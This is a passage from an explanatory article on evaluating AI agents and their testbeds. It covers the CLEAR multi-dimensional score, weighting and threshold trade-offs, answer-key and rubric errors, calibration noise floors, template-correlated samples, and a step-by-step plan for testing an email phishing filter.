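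The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of its tasks, with a severity of 0.25, also scores 0.99. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also multiply probability by severity, but they warn that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A company should therefore look at compliance and severity separately and review the worst violations one by one.

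### CLEAR: five dimensions for office work

The CLEAR framework evaluates enterprise AI agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. *Beyond Accuracy: A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Evaluating Enterprise Agentic AI Systems* (Mehta, 2025) applied it to six agents on 300 tasks in customer support, data analysis, process automation, software development, legal compliance and work involving several departments.

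Cost is the price of running the agent, latency is how long it takes, and efficacy is mostly accuracy. The main measure of assurance is policy adherence, the share of policy-relevant actions that break no rule. Reliability is the share of trials with eight successes in a row, based on ten runs of 60 tasks. The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$CLEAR=w_C C+w_L L+w_E E+w_A A+w_R R$$

The weights add up to 1, and each is 0.2 by default. Cost and latency are first rescaled so that the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The last column of the table applies the default formula to the published figures.

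| Agent | Accuracy | Cost per task | Seconds | Policy adherence | Eight successes in a row | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% | 0.80 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% | 0.74 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 | 5.9 | 0.82 | 55.7% | 0.70 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | 8.4 | 0.89 | 58.3% | 0.63 |
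| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% | 0.45 |

Reflexion, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own work, has the highest accuracy but the lowest combined score. Domain-Tuned, a smaller model trained for these kinds of tasks, costs about a nineteenth as much and is 3.8 points less accurate.

The reliability figures suggest that the agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time. If ReAct-GPT4 had the same 72.3% chance of solving each task, it would succeed eight times in a row only 7% of the time, rather than the reported 58.3%. One of Domain-Tuned's figures looks wrong, because its rate of eight successes in a row is higher than its rate of single successes, which is impossible on the same set of tasks. The 60 tasks may have been easier for it than the full 300, in which case the two columns are not comparable.

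### How well CLEAR predicts experts' judgements

Mehta asked 15 people who lead AI deployments in companies to rate how ready the agents were for use. Each judged results on 40 tasks, using a five-point scale. The combined score correlated with their ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.58 for accuracy and cost together and 0.41 for accuracy alone.

The paper describes this as predicting success in production, but the combined score correlates with experts' opinions about readiness, and nobody measured how the agents performed in production. If the experts saw the cost and reliability figures, some agreement was inevitable, because the combined score includes them.

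Fifteen experts is also a small sample, and the paper does not explain what the correlation was calculated over. If the data points were the six agents, a correlation of 0.83 would have a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.98. The p-value of 0.03 reported for accuracy alone would fit about 28 data points, which is not the number of agents, experts or tasks. The result supports the claim that these experts cared about more than accuracy, but it is weak evidence for the exact figures and does not show that equal weights are right.

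### What the three suites cover

| Property | TypedBench | Princeton suite | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, with the range of accuracy and the rate of changed answers | Yes, but only through average accuracy | No |
| Calibration | Yes, with a noise floor | Yes | No |
| Distribution shift | Partly: changed class shares, missing options and noisy text | Partly: changed data formats and tool interfaces | No |
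| Semantic drift | Only a 200-item check for changes in the hosted model | Recommended but not measured | No |
| Attribution | No | No | No |
| Traceability | No | Partly: whether steps repeat, and whether logs show rule violations | Not measured, though some tasks involve citations or audit trails |
| Cost of errors | Yes, with cost matrices | Partly: three levels of severity but no cost matrix | No; "cost" is the price of running the agent |

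None of the three suites tests attributions or checks whether a stated reason or citation reflects what determined the output. A company that needs either check has to add it separately. The row for semantic drift is nearly empty because measuring drift means repeating the tests over months, and a research paper usually reports a single round.

For systems that act or keep a memory, Pan and colleagues add two dimensions to the Princeton suite's four. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and restrict the system's decisions. Both affect how much damage a failure ultimately does. For example, an agent that deletes a file does less damage if the system has backups.

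### For and against a single score

A company choosing between agents has to weigh their strengths against each other, and a formula makes that weighting visible. Colleagues can dispute a weight of 0.2 more easily than a manager's overall impression. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) mostly criticizes total scores but accepts that a total can predict a specific outcome without measuring any single ability. Adding also makes sense when the quantities share a unit, as when a company adds an agent's running costs to the expected loss from its errors.

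The weights can be misleading, though. CLEAR's default formula gives all five dimensions a weight of 0.2, but cost and latency are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while policy adherence runs only from 0.82 to 0.93. The difference between the best and worst agent therefore changes the overall score by 0.20 points for cost but only 0.022 for policy adherence. This is how ReAct-GPT-o3 comes second despite having the worst reliability and the second-worst policy adherence. The rescaling also makes each agent's score depend on which other agents are included. Without Reflexion in the comparison, Plan-Execute's score would fall from 0.74 to 0.64, even though its own results would be the same.

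Changing the weights can change the ranking. For financial services, Mehta suggests weights of 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance. If the other three dimensions get 0.1 each, Plan-Execute overtakes ReAct-GPT-o3. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports similar effects in a suite that combines several benchmarks of how AI affects people. Giving every benchmark equal weight changed parts of the ranking, and leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed the order of the models Terra and Luna on the positive measures. Their scores were already close, so their order should not be given much importance.

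Overlapping tests can also skew a suite's average. If a suite has three metrics for confidence and one for wording, a plain average gives confidence three times the weight of wording. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this by combining metrics within each dimension first. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) points out that related benchmarks can still add useful measurements, so suites should limit their joint influence rather than delete them. It also studies how missing results shift the weights. If one model has no calibration results, its average depends more heavily on everything else and is no longer comparable with the average of a model that has a full set.

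Even with sensible weights, systems with equal totals can have different abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves this for tests that depend on more than one ability. In a simple case, one system solves only a maths question and another only a language question, and both score 1 out of 2. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured the effect in pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points. The median difference was 1.24 points overall, but 4.70 points on average across subjects. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because opposite advantages in different subjects cancel out in the overall figure but not in an average of absolute gaps.

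*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that evaluators report a separate score from 0 to 4 for each of eight dimensions. They may also calculate a weighted total if they declare and justify the weights before scoring. This prevents them from choosing weights that favour a preferred system, though the weights may still be poor.

### When minimum thresholds work better

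A total score lets strength in one area offset failure in another, which is sometimes unacceptable. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the example of a legal research system whose high score on calculations does not make up for a citation that leads nowhere. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real work, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service.

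In CLEAR, an agent can have a high combined score and still miss a minimum requirement. Mehta states that agents for critical work should succeed eight times in a row in at least 80% of cases. Domain-Tuned has a combined score of 0.87 but reaches only 72.8% on this measure, and the other five agents also fall below 80%.

Thresholds also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose them, and an 80% threshold passes an agent that scores 80.1% but fails one that scores 79.9%. Chance can also affect the result. With one result for each of 60 tasks, an agent with a true rate of 85% would fall below that threshold about 11% of the time. Thresholds also can't rank the agents that pass.

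A company can sometimes narrow its choice without weights or thresholds by removing any agent that another one beats on every measure. In Mehta's figures, Domain-Tuned beats both ReAct-GPT-o3 and ToolFormer on accuracy, cost, speed, policy adherence and reliability, so no positive weights could put either of them first. Mehta nevertheless lists ReAct-GPT-o3 among the agents with the best available trade-offs. The four remaining agents each have some advantage over the others, so choosing between them requires a judgement about what matters most.

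That judgement varies with the task. Rabanser and colleagues point out that consistency is essential for an agent that maintains software, but a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless. They also argue for stricter requirements when nobody reviews the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks everything it does, but a poor choice for issuing refunds without review.

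### Will better models fix the other properties?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving models would make it unnecessary to measure other properties only at perfect accuracy, because a system that is always right is also consistent and can state 100% confidence every time. They add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether their failures are predictable.

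More capable models did better on some properties but not others. In the Princeton results, calibration and compliance improved in newer models, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In TypedBench, the most accurate model ranked its own errors best but was the worst at detecting when the right option was missing. In UtilityBench, GPT-5.6 Sol answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 but declined fewer of those it should have declined.

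The consistency formula is part of the explanation. Suppose an agent's chance of solving each task rises from 10% to 50%. With many runs per task, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, because it now succeeds in about half its runs on tasks it used to fail nearly every time. If the chance then rises to 90%, consistency returns to 0.64, and at 99% it reaches 0.96. Models can therefore look less consistent for a while as they become more capable, and a small model can look consistent because it reliably fails. The newest models in the Princeton study date from April and May 2026. Stronger models have come out since, and some of those may already be in the range where consistency rises with capability on tasks like those in GAIA.

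## Whether the testbed itself can be trusted

A testbed's results depend on the system under test and also on the answer key, the rewordings, the judge and the choice of items. A fault in any of these last four can be mistaken for a fault in the system or hide a real one.

### Errors in the answer key

Suppose 3% of the labels in the email test are wrong. A perfect filter would then score only 97%. A filter that is right 95% of the time would score about 92.3%, and 37% of its apparent errors would be correct answers marked wrong.

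Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. Item response theory comes from exam design, where it estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. The chance that a model agrees with the key on a question is:

$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma(a(\theta-b))$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability of agreeing with the answer key is c for a very weak model and d for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, so the key is probably wrong.

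A language model that combined the opinions of several strong models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. This check is not fully independent, because a misconception that strong models share could cause a correct label to be both flagged as suspicious and judged wrong. The method also misses many bad labels. Of the 874 questions it flagged, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. But there are about 20 times as many unflagged questions, so they probably contain more than a third of the bad labels.

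A company does not have 114 filters to compare, but counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with each label worked nearly as well. Of the 200 labels that ranked highest by this count, 91.5% were wrong. Staff could start by rechecking the emails on which the company's best filters agree with each other but not with the label.

Checkers can also disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of 450 suspicious items in a set of human preferences between answers. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. Labels that a program derives from a rule avoid some of these problems, but the rule has to cover every case. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 check the labels in TypedBench, its answers matched every phishing label but differed from 10 of 330 labels for harmful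 requests. All ten came from three templates where the stated rule did not determine the answer.

### τ-bench with and without its faulty tasks

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, lists several kinds of error. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel flights in violation of the airline's policy. Some tasks are ambiguous or refer to past dates.

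With only the 26 verified tasks, the agents' accuracy generally rose. Predictability and safety improved almost universally, with the largest gain in calibration, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Rabanser and colleagues explain the gain in calibration by noting that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key marks its solution as wrong.

The same reasoning may explain part of the result for consistency. Suppose an agent solves every task in 80% of its runs and always states 80% confidence. Ten tasks have wrong keys that fail it every time:

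| | 40 sound tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 64% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 | 16 points |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.49 |

When a task's answer key is wrong, the agent fails that task in every run and so looks consistent. Removing the faulty tasks therefore improves accuracy and calibration but lowers consistency.

Leaving out nearly half the tasks may also have changed how hard the test is. Correcting the keys and rescoring the same runs would give a cleaner comparison. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench.

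Language models can help find such errors, but which errors they find depends on which runs they examine. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives instructions for a check in which the model examines only runs that the benchmark marked as failures, so it cannot find an answer key that accepts a wrong solution. *Veritas* (2026) reports this fault in an intermediate version of τ²-bench. In 24 airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so the scoring program cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing.

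An easy way to detect an unreliable testbed is to run an agent that does nothing. For an email test, this means scoring one program that lets everything through and another that blocks everything. *Beyond Leaderboards* includes such a check in its method and also compares its results with the real system where possible. In a project that used language models to convert database code, 108 of 216 converted units proved correct when checked against the original database, fewer than the conversion system had reported.

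### Rewordings, rubrics and judges

Rewording a question can change its meaning. Sharma and colleagues asked the model Jev about phishing in two negated forms. With "Is this email legitimate, i.e. NOT a phishing or social-engineering attack?", its accuracy stayed at 99%. With "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?", it fell to 76%. The drop may reflect sensitivity to wording, but a careful person could also decide that a doubtful email is probably legitimate and still not safe to trust. A tester should have people answer both versions of the question for a sample of emails before counting such drops as faults.

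Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, found a similar problem in the rubric, the instructions that define the labels. They audited a Japanese benchmark of 253 items in which a model reads a company's reply to an investor and rates it on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. They tested four models with five versions of the rubric. Between a literal version and one that stressed what such replies mean in practice, a model's labels matched on only 70.0% to 83.4% of the items, depending on the model.

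Most of the changes were between "weak commitment" and "neutral". A company that says it will consider a higher dividend "positively" may be making a cautious promise or politely avoiding one. But a balanced rubric and a very short one also produced different labels, agreeing on only 68% to 81% of them. The rubric versions differed in length and examples as well as in interpretation, so the audit cannot show which of these mattered.

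The choice of metric caused further trouble. Chang and colleagues fixed three requirements before they ranked the models: a metric had to leave enough room above a trivial strategy, rest on at least 50 items in the class that determines it, and show larger differences between models than chance would produce. Two of the five metrics failed:

- Within-one accuracy also accepts a label one step away from the right one. Always answering "weak commitment" scores 91% according to the paper, or 95% according to its own class counts.
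- Worst-class accuracy depends on the rarest class, which has two items, so it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Three ways of combining the results disagreed about third and fourth place when these two were included, but gave the same ranking without them. The rule is still too lenient on macro-F1, which passed because it uses all 253 items. Macro-F1 gives the five classes equal weight, so the two items in the rarest class determine a fifth of the score.

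Judges vary too. In the database project, a language-model judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. Random mistakes like these make systems harder to tell apart but rarely reverse a clear ranking. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped its judge's labels 1,000 times at realistic error rates, and the order of the models barely changed. The paper acknowledges that this simulation does not rule out systematic bias. For example, a judge that marks down short answers could rank a terse model last every time. To detect such a bias, testers can compare the judge's verdicts with people's separately for each system, or try other judges, as Thakur and colleagues did with BenchDrift.

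### The calibration error of a perfect filter

Sharma and colleagues call the noise floor of the expected calibration error (ECE) the null ECE. They estimate it by keeping the stated confidences and redrawing the outcomes as if every confidence were exactly right. The table shows how the floor falls as the sample grows, for a filter that spreads its verdicts evenly over confidences of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%:

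| Emails | Null ECE |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 |

An ECE of 0.04 would therefore be unremarkable with 500 emails but a clear sign of miscalibration with 5,000. The floor also depends on the confidences, because outcomes vary less at 99% than at 50%. In TypedBench, the floor ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 across questions with 500 items each, so comparing their raw ECEs would be misleading.

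Dividing the ECE by its floor gives about 1 on average for a perfectly calibrated model, and up to about 1.5 by chance. The ratio can be high even when the error is tiny. Jev had a ratio of 1.9 for judging the urgency of phishing emails, although its most probable answer was always right and its calibration error was 0.004 by a related measure. A report should therefore give both the ECE and the floor.

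### Repeat runs and a self-audit

A test of rewording also needs an equal number of repeat runs as a control, because redrawing outcomes does not show how much a system's answers vary when the input stays the same. If rewording changes 60 of 1,000 verdicts but sending the original emails twice changes 45, rewording may account for only about 15. The SIFT study of faithfulness detectors used retrained copies as the same kind of control.

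Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured repeatability and then audited the resulting ranking. Eight open models each listed the rules and conditions in a prompt several times. The average overlap between a model's lists ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across models.

When the prompts were resampled, the last model stayed last 99% of the time, but each of the top two kept its place only 68% of the time. The leader's score came from just three prompts. Sarkar had also measured some prompts more than once, and it was reasonable to keep either the results from the run with the larger time budget or the earliest ones. Switching from one to the other changed four of the eight models' results and lowered the share of perfectly repeated cases from 28% to 20%.

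More stable models also seemed more correct. Across seven models, the correlation between stability and correctness was between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on how Sarkar measured correctness. Without the one model that did worst on both, it was between 0.28 and 0.77, and none of the values was statistically significant. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so there are too few to tell whether stability predicts correctness among them.

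An earlier version of the study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew the claim after noticing that the test software timed out after 60 seconds and logged slow answers as connection failures. The cause of the failures remains unproven because the provider has since retired those models. Four of the eight ranked models also became unavailable within ten weeks of the measurements, which is a good reason to save every raw output. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends looking for faults in the instrument before blaming the system.

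### How much 500 items can show

For independent items, the 95% interval around an accuracy of p is roughly:

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 items and 50% accuracy, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or about ±4.4 points. At 95% accuracy it is ±1.9 points.

A test with many items can look more precise than it is. The test had 1,000 emails, but only 100 were attacks. Filter B caught 90 of them, so its catch rate has an interval of about ±6 points. Since each missed attack costs 20, B's total cost of 240 has an interval of about ±118, and A's cost of 810 has one of about ±192. These intervals are narrow enough to tell A and B apart, but distinguishing two filters whose costs differed by 50 would take a much larger test.

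The formula also assumes that the items' results are independent. This assumption fails when many items come from the same template. TypedBench's phishing program produces only about 590 distinct texts, ignoring differences in digits. For some results, Sharma and colleagues therefore calculated the interval by resampling whole templates. They drew templates at random with replacement, kept all the items from each, recalculated the result, and repeated this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

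The table shows how much each model saved per 10,000 tickets by acting on its probabilities instead of its top answer. A negative number is an extra cost.

| Model | Saving | Interval, resampling items | Interval, resampling 15 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −1,220 | −1,500 to −940 | −2,040 to −600 |
| Laya, English | 900 | 280 to 1,540 | −380 to 2,580 |
| Kev 4B | 3,980 | 3,000 to 4,960 | 2,140 to 5,780 |

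The intervals for Jev and Laya are more than twice as wide with templates, and Laya's saving is no longer clearly different from zero.

A simple formula shows why generating more items may not help. If each template has m items whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n items carry as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 500 items from 25 templates and a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same template, the effective sample size is about 75, and the confidence interval at 50% accuracy widens from ±4.4 to ±11 points. Generating 10,000 items from the same 25 templates would raise the effective sample size only to 83, so the tester needs more templates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 tasks from 47 templates and resamples by template.

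Real data can have the same structure. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents reviewed 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. All four were wrong about 574 of them, and 265 of those came from a single project.

### Chance findings across many tests

A testbed that measures many properties is likely to show some differences by luck. Suppose a company compares three equally good filters, two at a time, on six properties, which makes 18 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is about 60%.

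Holm's correction limits the risk of false positives across many comparisons. With 18 comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Chang and colleagues ran 90 comparisons between pairs of models under different rubrics and temperatures. Without correction, 41 were significant, far more than the four or five expected by chance, which is good evidence that some of the models differ. Only five remained significant after Holm's correction, so the audit can identify few of the differences with confidence.

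### Why one trained model is not enough

Some systems are themselves used as measuring instruments. A bank might treat a filter's output as the "riskiness" of an email, or a tester might treat a judge's score as the quality of an answer. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that testing a single trained model cannot establish that such a measurement is stable:

1. Training selects a model with low error, but many different models can have equally low error.
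2. Those models may give systematically different values for the same case.
3. If they do, the value depends on which model the developer happened to train, as well as on the case.
4. A test of one model cannot detect this, because the disagreement is between models.

Measurement stability here means that equally legitimate versions of a model agree about the same cases. Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. On later data, the models had similar accuracy, calibration and resistance to noise, but the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the temperature.

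This example calls for caution for two reasons. The models received different sensors by design, so they may differ more than two models from an ordinary retraining would. A thermometer can also show which reading is closer to the true temperature. If both models are always within one degree of it, they can never differ by more than two degrees, so checking their errors separately for hot and cold days would show the most they could disagree in each case.

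The argument is much stronger when there is no independent measurement to check scores against. Nobody can look up the true riskiness of an email, and the costs in UtilityBench come from language models' judgements of harm. A tester can still train several versions of a model, or use several judges, and compare their scores on the same items. Žliobaitė accepts that a model without measurement stability can still be useful for prediction or ranking.

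### Does the evidence settle the decision?

A reliable measurement may still be of the wrong thing. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a test for this. Let E be the evidence a benchmark records about a candidate and D the right decision about it. The benchmark is complete for that decision if some rule φ turns the evidence into the decision for every candidate:

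$$D=\varphi\circ E$$

A testbed's evidence is insufficient if two candidates can have the same evidence but call for different decisions. For example, filters A and B both have 95% accuracy, but a company that considers a missed attack 20 times as bad as a false alarm should choose B because it misses fewer attacks. The accuracy figures alone can't show this. Adding the number of each type of error does, at least if the company cares only about average cost.

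Mansouri and Arai applied the idea to public datasets. In Tox21, which covers the toxicity of chemicals, they asked whether seven laboratory tests determine the result of an eighth. By their criterion, 97.9% of the evidence was ambiguous. This figure overstates the problem, because one exception makes a whole group of chemicals ambiguous. Predicting the most common result in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of chemicals.

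They then decided only the clear cases and obtained the eighth result for the others, which lowered the error rate to 0.027%. But more than 99% of the chemicals needed the extra test, so the test would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision. In JARVIS, a materials dataset, the same approach cut errors from 20.3% to 0.128%, and the extra measurement was worthwhile if it cost up to 20.7% as much as an error. Whether a company should obtain missing evidence therefore depends on how its cost compares with that of the mistakes it would prevent.

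### A small testbed for the email filter

Suppose the company uses filter A and is considering B. It could build its testbed in this order:

1. **Write down the decision.** The choice is whether to replace A with B for all staff. Anything that could not affect this choice can stay out of the test.

2. **Set the costs.** A missed attack counts as 20 false alarms, with a range from 5 to 50 because departments disagree. The company also estimates the share of phishing from its own mail.

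3. **Collect and label real mail.** Two people label each email without seeing either filter's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. They record which attacks belong to the same campaign, since those are as closely related as items from one template.

4. **Add variations.** Staff reword a few hundred emails and check that the meaning is the same. They also make some changes that should alter the verdict, such as replacing a genuine payment address with a false one. Otherwise a filter that ignored the text would look perfectly stable.

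5. **Add controls.** The company runs unchanged emails as often as it runs reworded ones, calculates the null ECE, and scores the two programs that block everything or nothing.

6. **Choose the sample size.** Measuring a 90% catch rate to within 3 points takes about 385 attacks from separate campaigns. If campaigns average five emails with a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 845 attacks from 169 campaigns. The test can contain a larger share of attacks than normal mail does, as long as the company corrects for this when it calculates costs.

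7. **Fix the thresholds before running the test.** For example, B must be cheaper at every cost ratio from 5 to 50, with 95% intervals that exclude zero when the company resamples by campaign. Rewording may change at most 2 percentage points more verdicts than repeat runs do. Requiring B to pass every test does not make a wrong approval more likely, but each added test raises the chance of rejecting a good filter.

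8. **Compare the prediction with real use.** B runs silently beside A for a month. Emails that both filters block or both let through cost the same either way, so staff can measure the saving by labelling only those on which the filters disagree. At the rates in the original test, that is between 60 and 100 of every 1,000 emails. They also label a random sample of the mail that both let through, to look for attacks that neither filter catches. The original test predicts a saving of 570 per 1,000 emails. If the real saving is much smaller, the company should check the labels and the mix of mail before it blames the filter.
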